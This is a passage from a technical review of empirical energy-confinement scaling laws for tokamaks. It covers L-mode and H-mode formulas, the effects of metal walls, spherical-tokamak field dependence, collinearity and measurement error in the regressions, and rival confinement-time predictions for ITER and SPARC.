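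Other analysts soon fitted larger collections. *Global energy confinement scaling for neutral-beam-heated tokamaks* used 677 plasmas from seven machines. Physicists now call this state L-mode, for low confinement, and its standard formula became ITER89-P, which Yushmanov and colleagues published in 1990:

$$\tau_E = 0.048\,M^{0.5}\,I^{0.85}\,R^{1.2}\,a^{0.3}\,\kappa^{0.5}\,n^{0.1}\,B^{0.2}\,P^{-0.5}.$$

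As in the Alcator formulas, $n$ is in units of 10²⁰.

Some of these exponents did not come from regression. Ion mass varied little within each tokamak in the database, so Yushmanov and colleagues took its exponent of 0.5 from a separate survey of experiments with hydrogen and deuterium. The exponent for current was a compromise between the proportional rise in most tokamaks and a weaker one in the two large machines JET and JT-60. Even within L-mode, the exponents depended on how operators ran the machine. On JT-60, the extra energy that the plasma stored for each extra watt of heating depended strongly on current when a solid limiter set the plasma's edge, but only weakly when a divertor (a magnetic arrangement that leads the exhaust to a separate chamber) did. On the Soviet tokamak T-10, where microwaves heated the electrons, the dependence on density was much stronger than on the beam-heated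 machines.

The formula extrapolated well within its own regime. Riedel judged in *Random Coefficient H Mode Confinement Scalings* that ITER89-P had successfully predicted confinement in the next series of experiments.

### How the dominant loss sets the exponents

A short calculation shows where an exponent such as −0.5 can come from. Turbulence makes heat diffuse outwards, and the confinement time is inversely proportional to the diffusivity, the rate at which heat spreads. Suppose that the diffusivity grows as temperature to the power $s$. At fixed density and size, temperature is proportional to stored energy, which is $P\tau_E$. Then

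$$\tau_E \propto (P\tau_E)^{-s}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \tau_E \propto P^{-s/(1+s)}.$$

If the diffusivity does not depend on temperature, $s$ is 0 and power has no effect. If the diffusivity is proportional to temperature, $s$ is 1 and the exponent is −0.5, as in L-mode. If $s$ is 1.5, the exponent is −0.6. The exponent therefore depends on the turbulence that carries most of the heat, and it changes if a different kind takes over.

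*Anomalous thermal confinement in ohmically heated tokamaks* proposes such a change to explain how confinement in ohmic plasmas varies with density. In its model, turbulence involving electrons trapped in the weaker parts of the magnetic field produces the neo-Alcator rise. Confinement then levels off because of turbulence driven by the ion temperature gradient, which is how steeply the ions cool towards the edge. The model agreed reasonably well with experiments.

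Measurements on TEXT, a tokamak in Texas, connect the levelling-off to L-mode. In *Confinement time scaling in TEXT*, Bravenec, Gentle and colleagues studied ohmic plasmas over a fourfold range of density. At the higher densities, confinement levelled off close to the value that Goldston's formula for beam-heated plasmas gives with the ohmic power as $P$. The process that limits confinement in beam-heated plasmas may therefore also limit it in dense ohmic ones.

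When two processes remove heat together, their loss rates add:

$$\frac{1}{\tau_E} = \frac{1}{\tau_1} + \frac{1}{\tau_2}.$$

If $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ grow as some input to the powers $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$, the slope on logarithmic axes is

$$w_1\alpha_1 + w_2\alpha_2,$$

where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the shares of the heat that each process carries. Take a plasma in which $\tau_1$ is proportional to density and $\tau_2$ does not depend on it. At the starting density let $\tau_1$ be 1 second and $\tau_2$ be 4 seconds. The confinement time is 0.8 seconds and the slope is 0.8, so anyone who measures near this density finds a clean power law. At sixteen times the density that power law predicts 7.4 seconds. The true value is 3.2 seconds, and the slope has dropped to 0.2. The process that limits the plasma at high density carried a fifth of the heat at the start, and a fit to a narrow range of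 densities would not have separated it from the other.

### What TFTR and JET achieved

TFTR began operating in 1982, and the European tokamak JET, in England, began in 1983. Their designers had set the goals in the 1970s, when most of the data came from ohmic plasmas or plasmas with weak external heating. TFTR was meant to reach breakeven, where fusion power equals heating power. JET had the less specific aim of producing plasmas close to reactor conditions, with enough fusion to show how the fusion products heat the plasma.

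The ohmic results roughly matched the ohmic formula, neo-Alcator, but the same formula would have greatly overestimated confinement with strong beam heating. For a hypothetical deuterium plasma of TFTR's size, with a current of 2.2 megaamperes, a field of 5 teslas, a density of 0.5 × 10²⁰ per cubic metre and 20 megawatts of heating, neo-Alcator gives an energy confinement time of 0.51 seconds. ITER89-P gives 0.11 seconds, so an ohmic forecast would have been almost five times too high.

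Both machines then achieved better confinement than L-mode. In 1986 TFTR's operators discovered that driving absorbed gas out of the carbon wall before a pulse produced "supershots", whose confinement was two to three times the L-mode value. In 1994 TFTR produced 10.7 megawatts of fusion power, about 0.27 times its heating power. JET used the H-mode and reached 16 megawatts in 1997, about 0.67 times its heating power.

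Neither machine reached breakeven. Gain also depends on temperature, fuel mixture and how much of the fusion comes directly from beam particles, so these figures do not measure the error in any confinement formula. They do show that the L-mode formula underestimated what the machines could achieve. Earlier, the ohmic formula had overestimated performance.

### H-mode, a break in the favourable direction

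In 1982 Fritz Wagner and colleagues were heating plasmas with neutral beams on ASDEX, a tokamak with a divertor. Above a certain heating power, the plasma switched abruptly to a state in which it held its heat about twice as long. They called this state H-mode, for high confinement. In H-mode, the turbulence in a thin layer at the plasma's edge dies down, probably because neighbouring bands of plasma flow at different speeds and tear the eddies apart. The edge layer acts as a barrier, so pressure builds up steeply behind it and raises the temperature of the whole plasma.

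Most of the plasma's volume lies inside the barrier, where turbulence still carries the heat. This may be why Riedel's fit to early H-mode data from six tokamaks had exponents close to those of ITER89-P. The two fits differed mostly in overall level. The table compares the formulas for the ITER design of around 1990, with a planned current of 22 megaamperes. The neo-Alcator time comes from inserting that design's values into the formula above, although ITER was not intended to run on ohmic heating alone.

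| | Neo-Alcator (ohmic) | ITER89-P (L-mode) | Riedel (H-mode) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent on density | 1 | 0.1 | 0.11 |
| Exponent on power | 0 | −0.5 | −0.49 |
| Exponent on current, at fixed field | −1 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Predicted confinement time | 13 s | 1.95 s | 4.65 s |

The agreement between the exponents in L-mode and H-mode is partly a result of how Riedel chose the data. Riedel removed a few influential outliers and plasmas whose energy was still changing, after which the data from individual machines looked more like L-mode. The database also had only one large tokamak, JET, so the fit could not separate an effect of size from a peculiarity of JET. The later IPB98(y,2) scaling has steeper exponents for both density and power. For ITER as now planned, it predicts an energy confinement time of 3.6 seconds, compared with about 1.6 seconds from ITER89-P.

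The statistical uncertainty on the L-mode forecast applies only while the plasma stays in L-mode. For the 1990 design, ordinary regression gave a range of ±14% at two standard deviations. When Yushmanov and colleagues allowed for differences between tokamaks, the range widened to about ±40%, or 1.2 to 2.7 seconds. The H-mode prediction of 4.65 seconds is far above this range.

H-mode confines energy better than the earlier trend predicted, but a plasma enters it only if enough power crosses its edge. A forecaster who uses an H-mode formula therefore has to show separately that the new machine will reach that power threshold.

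### Metal walls

None of these formulas has a term for the wall material. Most of the machines that supplied data for IPB98(y,2) had carbon surfaces facing the plasma, so the fit includes any effect carbon had on confinement. Carbon is unsuitable for a reactor because it erodes and traps tritium, the radioactive part of the fuel. ASDEX Upgrade, the successor to ASDEX, replaced its carbon tiles with tungsten in stages. It last ran with carbon components in 2006, and its data with a full tungsten wall start in 2008. JET restarted in 2011 with an "ITER-like wall", which has beryllium around the main chamber and tungsten in the divertor.

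Confinement got worse on both machines. Sips and colleagues collected about 3,300 measurements from five tokamaks, all with a safety factor near the value of 3 planned for ITER. They divided the measured confinement times by those predicted by IPB98(y,2), a ratio known as the H-factor. With metal walls, the H-factor was 0.8 to 0.9 at low heating power or low plasma pressure, and it reached about 1.0 only when the heating power was twice that needed to enter H-mode.

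Much of the loss came from the steps operators had to take to protect the plasma from tungsten, which radiates energy very strongly when its atoms reach the hot core. Both machines needed strong gas injection at the edge to stop heavy impurities from building up, and the gas affected confinement, as Verdoolaege and colleagues explain. Carbon impurities had also helped in some ways. When experimenters added nitrogen, which cools the edge by radiation much as carbon had, they recovered part of the lost confinement.

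The wall changed the exponents as well as the level. Verdoolaege and colleagues fitted each machine separately before and after the change:

| Machine and wall | Measurements | Current | Field | Density | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JET, carbon | 2,235 | 1.1 | 0.16 | 0.31 | −0.76 |
| JET, ITER-like | 600 | 1.1 | −0.16 | 0.07 | −0.57 |
| ASDEX Upgrade, carbon | 1,384 | 1.5 | −0.26 | 0.03 | −0.66 |
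| ASDEX Upgrade, tungsten | 767 | 1.6 | −0.30 | 0.06 | −0.53 |

On both machines, confinement fell less steeply with power once the walls were metal. IPB98(y,2) has a power exponent of −0.69, so JET's H-factor with the new wall grows as $P^{0.12}$. Doubling the power would raise the H-factor from 0.85 to 0.92 on JET and from 0.85 to 0.95 on ASDEX Upgrade. This accounts for much of the recovery that Sips and colleagues found at high power. The weaker power dependence on JET may be partly an artefact, because density and power tended to rise together in the carbon data and the fit could have failed to separate their effects fully.

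A shortfall of 10% or 15% would matter for ITER. Fusion heats the plasma, so a loss of stored energy reduces the heating and lowers the stored energy further. Sips and colleagues calculated that running ITER at 13.5 megaamperes instead of 15 would reduce the stored energy by 20% and the fusion power from 500 to 317 megawatts. If the machine could run at 16.5 megaamperes, it would produce 500 megawatts even with an H-factor of 0.88. They also advised assuming poorer confinement at low pressure in simulations of ITER, because the plasma must pass through that phase before fusion can supply most of the heat.

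They nevertheless concluded that the data were consistent with ITER's goals, although in metal-walled machines only the best plasmas had reached the required performance. No machine has yet combined all the relevant conditions. Data from carbon-walled machines covered ITER's expected parameters, but metal-walled machines had not reached ITER's low rate of particle collisions. The ITER project has since changed its planned wall from beryllium to tungsten, so JET's wall is now a less exact model for ITER's.

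JET's later results with the metal wall were much better than its first ones. It released 59 megajoules of fusion energy in a single pulse in 2021 and 69 in 2023, compared with about 22 in 1997, when the wall was carbon. More heating power and longer pulses contributed to those records, so the records are only indirect evidence that confinement recovered.

One way to include the wall in a fit is to give each wall its own constant. When Verdoolaege and colleagues restricted the database to plasmas similar to ITER's, one method predicted a confinement time of 3.5 seconds for ITER. Another method gave a similar prediction once JET's metal-wall data had a separate constant. The regression does not determine which constant applies to ITER, so the analyst must choose. Riedel had raised this problem for the early H-mode data, writing that "statistics is of little help" if differences between tokamaks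 come from a few important factors, such as wall material.

Even treating the wall's surface can change the fitted exponents. Wang and colleagues cite experiments on NSTX, an American spherical tokamak, where plasmas responded differently to the usual inputs depending on whether operators treated the wall with boron or lithium. The trends agreed better when physicists compared the plasmas by how often their particles collided, which suggests that the two treatments changed the state of the plasma rather than the underlying physics.

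### Magnetic field in spherical tokamaks

A spherical tokamak's major radius is less than twice its minor radius, so its plasma has a narrow central hole, like a cored apple. The first such machines ran at fields of 0.5 teslas or less and had H-factors of about 0.7. Confinement then improved quickly as fields rose. On Globus-M2, a small machine in St Petersburg, energy confinement time varied as $I^{0.53}B^{1.05}$, compared with $I^{0.93}B^{0.15}$ in the IPB98(y,2) scaling.

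Kurskiev, Minaev and colleagues (2025), in *Hot-Ion Modes in Globus-M2 and Saturation of Energy Confinement Time Scaling*, traced the improvement to the electrons. They compared two plasmas with the same density and heating, one with a current of 0.3 megaamperes and a field of 0.7 teslas, the other with 0.4 megaamperes and 0.9 teslas. The overall confinement time rose from 7.5 to 11.5 milliseconds. The electron confinement time rose from 4.0 to 7.5 milliseconds, while the ion confinement time stayed at about 22. The overall rise, a factor of 1.5, is consistent with the factor of 1.36 predicted by IPB98(y,2), because each measurement has an error of about 20%. The separate electron and ion times are more informative because they show which loss decreased.

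That loss came from fine-scale electron turbulence, which weakens when collisions become rarer. A stronger field gives a hotter plasma with fewer collisions, so confinement improves steeply. Theorists had long expected this improvement to stop, because turbulence driven by the ion temperature gradient should grow when collisions are rare. Fast rotation, which the heating beams supply, can suppress that turbulence. On Globus-M2, deuterium beams spun the plasma faster than hydrogen beams and kept ion losses near the minimum set by collisions, although the average ion mass of the plasma rose only from 1.6 to 1.8. The mass term in a confinement formula may therefore partly reflect the momentum of the beams.

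ST40, a spherical tokamak built by Tokamak Energy in Oxfordshire, has reached a magnetic field of 2.1 teslas, more than twice that of any other spherical tokamak. Its team varied the field from about 0.6 to 1.7 teslas. In H-mode, confinement rose with field only up to somewhere between 0.8 and 1.1 teslas.

Analyses of ST40 disagree about the slope before that point. In a 2025 preprint, *Overview of ST40 Results and Future*, Asunta gave an exponent of 1.66 up to 0.9 teslas. Wang and colleagues quote an exponent of about 2.3 up to 0.8 teslas, with almost no dependence above that, from the published version, *Overview of ST40 results and future*, by Asunta, Abouelazayem and colleagues. At a 2026 conference, Dnestrovskii, Sladkomedova and colleagues reported an exponent of only 0.76 up to 1.1 teslas in *The confinement analysis in ST40 spherical tokamak*.

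Differences in method probably explain part of the gap. The preprint describes the density as roughly constant, but Dnestrovskii and colleagues found that it had risen along with the field. The experiment could not separate the effects of density and field, so they assumed an exponent of 0.5 for density and attributed some of the improvement to it. They also corrected for fast beam particles that escape before they heat the plasma. More escape at low field, so the correction raises the confinement times there and makes the increase with field less steep.

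The cause of the levelling-off is also unsettled. According to the preprint, ion heat losses in H-mode rose from near the collisional minimum at 0.8 teslas to about four times that level at 1.7, which fits the theory that ion turbulence takes over. The 2026 poster by Dnestrovskii and colleagues instead puts H-mode ion losses close to the minimum. Their paper suggests that magnetic fluctuations are responsible, since these grew with field in H-mode. In L-mode they did not grow, and confinement kept rising slowly across the whole range, as $B^{0.32}$, whereas in the preprint L-mode confinement levelled off as well.

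Future spherical tokamaks are to run at 4 or 5 teslas, so predictions of their confinement time depend heavily on the exponent used for magnetic field. Raising the field from 1.1 to 4 teslas multiplies the predicted time by 3.9 with the Globus-M2 exponent, but by 1.2 with the exponent in IPB98(y,2). Dnestrovskii and colleagues found that confinement times in ST40 were close to the IPB98(y,2) predictions above 1.1 teslas. Kurskiev and colleagues combined Globus-M2 data with earlier results from ST40 and put the limit at about 1.4 times the confinement time given by that formula. They recommend basing predictions for new machines on models of the physics.

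Confinement on ST40 also improves with plasma current, and Asunta expects that a higher current could raise the magnetic field at which confinement stops improving. The levelling-off is clearest in plasmas at 390 kiloamperes. The team has a second series at 500 kiloamperes, but it includes no low-field plasmas, so it does not show where the rise would have ended.

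## Predictors that rose together in past machines

The ST40 team could not fully separate the effect of magnetic field from that of density, because both rose in the same experiment. Databases covering many tokamaks have the same problem, which statisticians call collinearity, because many of their predictors rise and fall together. A formula fitted to such data can work badly for a machine that breaks this pattern, even if it works well for machines that follow it.

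### Two inputs that always rise together

Suppose that confinement time depends only on current and size,

$$\tau_E = C\,I^{\alpha}R^{\beta},$$

and that every past machine had a current proportional to its size, $I = kR$. Substituting gives

$$\tau_E = C\,k^{\alpha}R^{\alpha+\beta}.$$

The data determine only the sum of the exponents. If the sum is 2.5, then exponents of 1.0 for current and 1.5 for size fit exactly as well as 1.5 and 1.0. The two formulas disagree only about machines with a new ratio of current to size:

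| New machine | Gain with exponents (1.0, 1.5) | Gain with exponents (1.5, 1.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Double the size and current | 5.66 | 5.66 |
| Double the size, same current | 2.83 | 2.00 |
| Same size, double the current | 2.00 | 2.83 |

More data from machines with the old ratio would not help to choose between them.

Real tokamaks come close to this pattern because, at a given field, shape and safety factor, the current that a plasma can carry is proportional to its size, and larger plasmas also need more heating. In the database that Verdoolaege and colleagues analysed, the correlation between the logarithms of current and loss power was 0.83, and between those of current and major radius it was 0.69. The correlation between current and inverse aspect ratio fell from 0.79 in the 1998 data to 0.49 as the database grew.

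Three inputs can also vary together. Yushmanov and colleagues found that the shape index $0.32\,R\,a^{-0.75}\kappa^{0.5}$ is close to 1 in nearly every tokamak. Multiplying a formula by a power of this index therefore hardly changes its fit, which is partly how they converted their own formulas into close copies of most rival ones. For example, multiplying ITER89-P by the square root of the index raises its exponent on major radius from 1.2 to 1.7. This changes predictions for typical machines in the database by about 10% at most, but it raises the prediction for the 1990 ITER design, which has an index of 1.6, by 26%.

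The effect of size is particularly hard to estimate because operators can hardly vary size within one machine. Riedel (2018), in *On dimensionally correct power law scaling expressions for L mode confinement*, estimated it by comparing the averages of different tokamaks. For plasmas heated by neutral beams and bounded by a limiter, this meant fitting four constants to only seven machines. The size exponent was 1.22 and the current exponent was 1.02. When Riedel added other kinds of L-mode plasma, the size exponent rose to 1.55 and the current exponent fell to 0.86. The predicted confinement time for the ITER design of that time rose from 1.82 to 2.27 seconds.

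Three of the seven machines had also each run at only one magnetic field strength. Riedel tried several ways of filling in the missing field exponents, and the choice made little difference to the ITER prediction. But it changed the prediction by about 20% for CIT, a proposed compact machine with a 10-tesla field, because the data contained little information about how confinement varies with field at a constant size.

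### Variance inflation factors and condition indices

A variance inflation factor measures how much collinearity increases the uncertainty of one exponent. The analyst regresses the logarithm of input $j$ on the logarithms of all the other inputs. If that regression has an R-squared of $R_j^2$, the factor is

$$\text{VIF}_j = \frac{1}{1-R_j^2}.$$

An input unrelated to the others has a variance inflation factor of 1. If the others account for 80% of an input's variation, its factor is 5, and the standard error of its exponent is $\sqrt5$, or about 2.2, times as large as it would be without the overlap. If a formula has only two inputs and their correlation is 0.83, each has a factor of 3.2.

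Condition indices identify combinations of inputs that barely varied. The analyst puts the logarithms into a matrix $X$, with one column for each input and usually a column of ones for the constant, and scales the columns to equal length. The eigenvectors of $X^{T}X$ are independent directions through the data, and each eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ measures how much the data extend along one direction. The condition index for that direction is

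$$\eta_k = \sqrt{\frac{\lambda_{\max}}{\lambda_k}}.$$

A large condition index means that the data provide little information about that combination of inputs. For two inputs with correlation $r$, measured from their averages, the eigenvalues are proportional to $1+r$ and $1-r$. A correlation of 0.83 gives an index of only 3.3. Reaching 30, a common threshold for serious collinearity, requires a correlation of 0.998. Including the constant can raise the index considerably and make it depend partly on the units, because a logarithm that varies little around a large average looks much like a column of ones.

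### A size exponent that fell with each new fit

The size exponent was 1.97 in IPB98(y,2). It was 1.71 ± 0.32 in ITPA20, the standard fit of 2020, which predicts a confinement time of 3.07 ± 0.46 seconds for ITER instead of 3.62. In a variant called ITPA20-IL, which uses only plasmas broadly similar to ITER's, it was 1.19. Verdoolaege (2023) gives the full formula for this variant as

$$\tau_E = 0.067\,I^{1.29}B^{-0.13}n^{0.15}P^{-0.644}R^{1.19}(1+\delta)^{0.56}\kappa^{0.67}M^{0.30},$$

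where $\delta$ is the triangularity, a measure of how far the plasma's cross-section resembles a letter D.

ITPA20-IL predicts a confinement time of 2.90 seconds for ITER, a fifth less than IPB98(y,2) does. *The updated ITPA global H-mode confinement database* suggests that its weaker dependence on size may explain the lower prediction. The size exponent fell by 0.78, but the current exponent rose from 0.93 to 1.29, which offsets part of the reduction because ITER has a much larger current than existing tokamaks as well as a larger radius. Doubling the size alone multiplies confinement time by 3.9 under IPB98(y,2) and by 2.3 under ITPA20-IL, a ratio of 1.7. If the current also doubles, the factors are 7.5 and 5.6, and the ratio falls to 1.3.

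The same compensation keeps the stated uncertainty of the ITER prediction small. Verdoolaege gives an uncertainty of 0.29 for the size exponent. When the radius increases from 3 metres to ITER's 6.2 metres, that alone would change the prediction by 23%. The stated uncertainty of the whole prediction is smaller, at 16%, because a fit with too low a size exponent tends to have too high a current exponent. As Verdoolaege and colleagues explain, such errors need not affect predictions much unless a new plasma departs from the correlations in the database.

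The exponents also depend on which other inputs the formula includes. *Revisiting confinement scalings and fusion performance with a perspective optimized for extrapolation* (Butt, Verdoolaege and colleagues, 2026) fitted the 2020 database with between one and nine inputs. With only current, size and power, the size exponent was 1.07 and R-squared was 0.935. Adding elongation and density raised the size exponent to 1.49. With all nine inputs, the size exponent reached 1.70 and the current exponent fell from 1.32 to 0.98, but R-squared rose only to 0.957.

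### The search for the plasmas behind the drift

In 2026 Hall, Zhang and colleagues, in *Confinement scaling with machine size*, examined whether collinearity had caused the fall in the size exponent. They compared the database versions of 1998, 2004 and 2020, using only H-mode plasmas whose edges release heat in regular bursts, as is usual in H-mode. They left out spherical tokamaks, whose physics differs, and dropped inverse aspect ratio from the formula because it varied less without them. Then they fitted the same formula to each version by ordinary regression:

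| Database version | Measurements | Current | Field | Density | Power | Size | R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 1,244 | 1.1 | 0.085 | 0.32 | −0.62 | 1.7 | 0.98 |
| 2004 | 2,533 | 1.2 | −0.11 | 0.27 | −0.57 | 1.4 | 0.97 |
| 2020 | 5,919 | 1.2 | −0.096 | 0.17 | −0.65 | 1.3 | 0.96 |

The 1998 data give a size exponent of 1.7 here, so part of the drop from the published 1.97 comes from the choice of formula and data. Most of the remaining drop had happened by 2004, before JET and ASDEX Upgrade had full metal walls, so the new walls cannot be the main cause.

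Collinearity was substantial in all three versions. Two directions in the data, mainly involving the constant, current, density and size, had condition indices of 30 or more. The variance inflation factors for current and size were above 5. But the standard errors remained small because the database had thousands of measurements with little scatter. Hall and colleagues concluded that collinearity makes the exponents less stable but cannot by itself explain the steady fall.

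Small standard errors are weaker evidence than they appear, since the measurements are not independent. The standard error of an exponent is

$$\text{SE}_j = \frac{\sigma}{s_j\sqrt{n}}\sqrt{\text{VIF}_j},$$

where $\sigma$ is the residual scatter, $s_j$ the spread of the input's logarithm and $n$ roughly the number of independent measurements. Suppose that $\sigma$ is 0.15, $s_j$ is 0.4 and the inflation factor is 5. With 5,919 independent measurements the standard error is 0.01. But size varies almost entirely between machines, and the 2020 selection has only 15 of them. With 15 independent measurements the standard error would be 0.22, which is closer to the uncertainties stated for the ITPA20 exponents. A fall from 1.7 to 1.3 would then be much less surprising.

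Hall and colleagues found other evidence by searching for the measurements that lowered the size exponent. They gave each of the 1,289 measurements added in 2004 a probability of being influential, drew many candidate groups using those probabilities, and looked for small groups that lowered the exponent as far as possible. Adding the resulting "influential" group to the older data lowered the exponent to about 1.2, while adding the remaining "non-influential" measurements left it almost unchanged. They repeated the search with the 3,386 measurements added in 2020, and the influential group again lowered the exponent to about 1.2.

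A search like this would find some influential points in any scattered data, even if nothing physical set them apart. Hall and colleagues therefore trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to recognise the influential points from the state of the plasma. Because these points were a minority, the researchers added artificial examples of them to the training data.

The same four quantities were the best predictors for both sets of new measurements, although the two sets shared no data. In order of importance, they were the ratio of plasma pressure to magnetic pressure, the collision frequency, the safety factor near the edge, and the radius of the ions' circular paths relative to the size of the plasma. The classifier's balanced accuracy (its average success rate on the two groups) was 77% for the 2004 additions and 74% for the 2020 additions. Guessing would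 give 50%, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

The influential points formed two clusters, one at low pressure with moderate to frequent collisions and one at high pressure with rare collisions. Most other points lay in between. Hall and colleagues believe that size has a weaker effect in these two clusters, and that the overall exponent fell as the database gained more plasmas from them. The collinearity was similar in both groups, which supports their view that something other than collinearity caused the difference. Riedel had similarly warned that an L-mode fit to a mixture of plasma types would change systematically as the mixture changed.

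This could also explain the particularly low exponent in ITPA20-IL. Nearly all the plasmas removed from the database to make that selection were non-influential, so removing them gave the influential ones more weight.

Hall and colleagues then fitted the two groups in the 2020 database separately. For the non-influential plasmas they obtained

$$\tau_E = 0.04\,I^{1.1}B^{0.065}n^{0.35}P^{-0.71}R^{1.7}\kappa^{0.77}M^{0.14},$$

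and for the influential ones

$$\tau_E = 0.177\,I^{1.5}B^{-0.25}n^{-0.19}P^{-0.62}R^{0.56}\kappa^{0.73}M^{0.54}.$$

The first formula predicts 3.8 seconds for ITER, and the second predicts 1.9. The printed constants are rounded, so they give these values only approximately. For SPARC, a compact tokamak with a very strong magnetic field that Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building in Massachusetts, the predictions are 0.88 and 0.46 seconds. Hall and colleagues regard the second formula as a description of past plasmas and advise against using it for prediction.

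The classifier gave both ITER and SPARC an 84% probability of belonging to the non-influential group, which favours the longer predicted confinement times. A forecaster who combines the two ITER predictions should treat the 84% as approximate, not as a measured frequency, because artificial training examples distort a classifier's probabilities. The classifier is also extrapolating, because ITER's ions will follow smaller paths, relative to the plasma, than those in any existing tokamak.

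The results come from a conference paper, and a fuller account was still under review at the journal *Nuclear Fusion*. Hall and colleagues note that some of the other exponent changes agree with published work, including a 2026 paper by Angioni and colleagues.

Physics-based modelling gives some independent support for the stronger dependence on size. In *Full-radius integrated modelling of the H-mode confinement dependence on plasma size*, Luda di Cortemiglia found a size dependence largely consistent with IPB98(y,2) and more favourable than ITPA20-IL. The same model suggests that ITER could significantly exceed a gain of ten.

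### Errors in the measured inputs

Ordinary regression assumes that the analyst knows every input exactly. Random errors in an input spread the points out along its axis and make the fitted line too flat. With a single input, the expected slope is

$$\text{fitted slope} = \text{true slope}\times\frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2},$$

where $s$ is the real spread of the input and $e$ the typical size of its errors. If the logarithm of loss power has a spread of 1 and an error of 0.14, the slope shrinks by only 2%.

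Collinearity increases the bias. When a formula has several inputs, the regression estimates the effect of power from the variation in power that the other inputs do not explain. If they explain 90% of the variation in power, $s^2$ drops from 1 to 0.1 and the slope shrinks by 16%. Some of the missing effect then appears in the exponents of the other inputs.

In confinement data, the bias makes confinement seem to fall with power more steeply than it really does. Confinement time is stored energy divided by loss power, so if confinement time varies as $P^{\alpha}$, stored energy varies as $P^{1+\alpha}$. Errors in power shrink the fitted exponent $1+\alpha$ towards zero, which pushes $\alpha$ towards −1.

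Cordey, Snipes and colleagues tested how much this matters in *The scaling of confinement in ITER with β and collisionality*. Typical errors were about 14% in both loss power and stored energy. Ordinary regression gave a power exponent of −0.65. When they used stored energy as an input instead of power, the exponent on stored energy was almost zero, which would mean heating power had hardly any effect on confinement.

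They then used an errors-in-variables method, which divides each variable by its estimated error and finds the surface closest to the points in all directions, whereas ordinary regression minimises only the errors in confinement time. The exponent on power was −0.61 with the estimated errors and −0.45 with an assumed 25% error in power. If all the plasma's dimensions grow together, confinement time rises as size to the power 2.0 in the ordinary fit and 1.6 in the fit with a 25% error in power.

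In IPB98(y,2), confinement worsens as the plasma's pressure rises relative to that of the magnetic field, but experiments on DIII-D and JET that varied this ratio while holding other conditions constant showed virtually no such effect. Cordey and colleagues therefore considered an error as large as 25%. Assuming an error that large removes the effect from the fitted formula. The error had been estimated at 14%, but that estimate left out losses such as radiation, so the true error was probably larger.

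A check of the data also found that measurement errors exceeded the real variation in two combinations of the inputs, one mostly ion mass and the other mostly elongation. Restricting the data to deuterium plasmas with shapes and safety factors like ITER's reduced this problem and allowed a fit with five inputs instead of eight.

At ITER's normal pressure, the choice of method made little difference. IPB98(y,2) gave 3.66 seconds and the fit with a 25% error gave 3.24, with two other fits in between. At a pressure about 50% higher, where there were few data, the fit with a 25% error gave 2.25 seconds, 1.6 times the 1.38 seconds from IPB98(y,2).

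*Robust analysis of trends in noisy tokamak confinement data* (Verdoolaege, Shabbir and Hornung, 2016) describes a more recent method, geodesic least squares, which handles errors in every variable and is less sensitive to outliers. For most single machines, it gave results much like those of ordinary regression. No such method can separate the effects of two inputs that always varied together.

### Predictions for ITER and SPARC

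The rival fits give a wide range of confinement times for the two machines:

| Fit | ITER (seconds) | SPARC (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| IPB98(y,2) | 3.6 | 0.77 |
| ITPA20 | 3.1 | 0.77 |
| Same method, metal-walled machines only | – | 0.52 |
| Butt and colleagues, three inputs | 2.9 | 0.68 |
| Butt and colleagues, four inputs | – | 0.58 |
| Hall and colleagues, non-influential plasmas | 3.8 | 0.88 |
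| Hall and colleagues, influential plasmas | 1.9 | 0.46 |

(The ITER figure for the three-input formula comes from inserting the operating values used for IPB98(y,2) in the first section.)

IPB98(y,2) and ITPA20 give different predictions for ITER but similar ones for SPARC. SPARC is between ASDEX Upgrade and JET in size, so a different size exponent has much less effect on its prediction. SPARC's planned current of 8.7 megaamperes is unusually large for a machine of that size, and its field of 12.2 teslas is more than twice ITER's.

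Butt and colleagues prefer formulas with three or four inputs because these were best at predicting later tokamaks from earlier ones. Both include a penalty for metal walls. To reach its planned performance, SPARC would need a current of 9.6 megaamperes according to the three-input formula, or 11.1 according to the four-input one. At 11.1 megaamperes and full field, the safety factor would fall to about 2.7, close to the point where the plasma becomes unstable.

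SPARC has not yet produced a confinement measurement. Commonwealth Fusion Systems was still building it at the end of September 2026, according to *How the Alcator C-Mod tokamak blazed the CFS trail to fusion power* (Shankland, 2026). A month earlier, Shankland wrote in *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy* (2026) that operation would start "in coming months" with low-power plasmas.

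A measurement from SPARC should help separate the effects of current and size, because few past machines had so much current for their size. It will be harder to interpret if field, density and wall material all differ from those of earlier machines. The company may also first try for net fusion energy in L-mode at full field, and an L-mode result would not test any of the H-mode formulas in the table.

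## Choosing the curve: power laws, flexible models and physical constraints

The rival predictions for ITER and SPARC all come from power laws. A more flexible curve would usually match past measurements better, but that is a poor reason to choose it, because even a curve that predicts new measurements well on familiar machines can fail badly on an unfamiliar one.

### A neural network against a power law

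Wang and colleagues compared several kinds of curve on their 7,546 H-mode measurements from 18 tokamaks, including a power law, an ordinary neural network and a Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN). A KAN is a neural network that learns a separate curved function for each connection, while an ordinary network learns only a multiplier. Both networks had about 640 adjustable numbers, and the power law had ten. They ran the whole procedure ten times, each time with a new random split of the data and new starting values for the networks.

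The KAN did best on a random fifth of the measurements, with an R-squared of 0.968, against 0.924 for the power law, and a typical error of 35 milliseconds instead of 53. Wang and colleagues then held back groups of measurements with extreme inputs. The table gives the average R-squared over the ten runs, with a hybrid of the power law and the KAN in the last column.

| Held-back measurements | Number | Power law | Ordinary network | KAN | Hybrid |
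|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random fifth | about 1,500 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Highest tenth in density | 755 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Highest tenth in loss power | 755 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Highest tenth in current | 755 | 0.62 | 0.60 | −0.75 | 0.65 |
| Most unusual combinations of five inputs | 755 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.93 |
| Field above 4 teslas | 86 | 0.78 | −0.19 | −7.67 | 0.44 |
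| Major radius above 3 metres | 120 | 0.35 | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Inverse aspect ratio above 0.5 | 277 | −0.34 | below 0 | below 0 | −1.40 |

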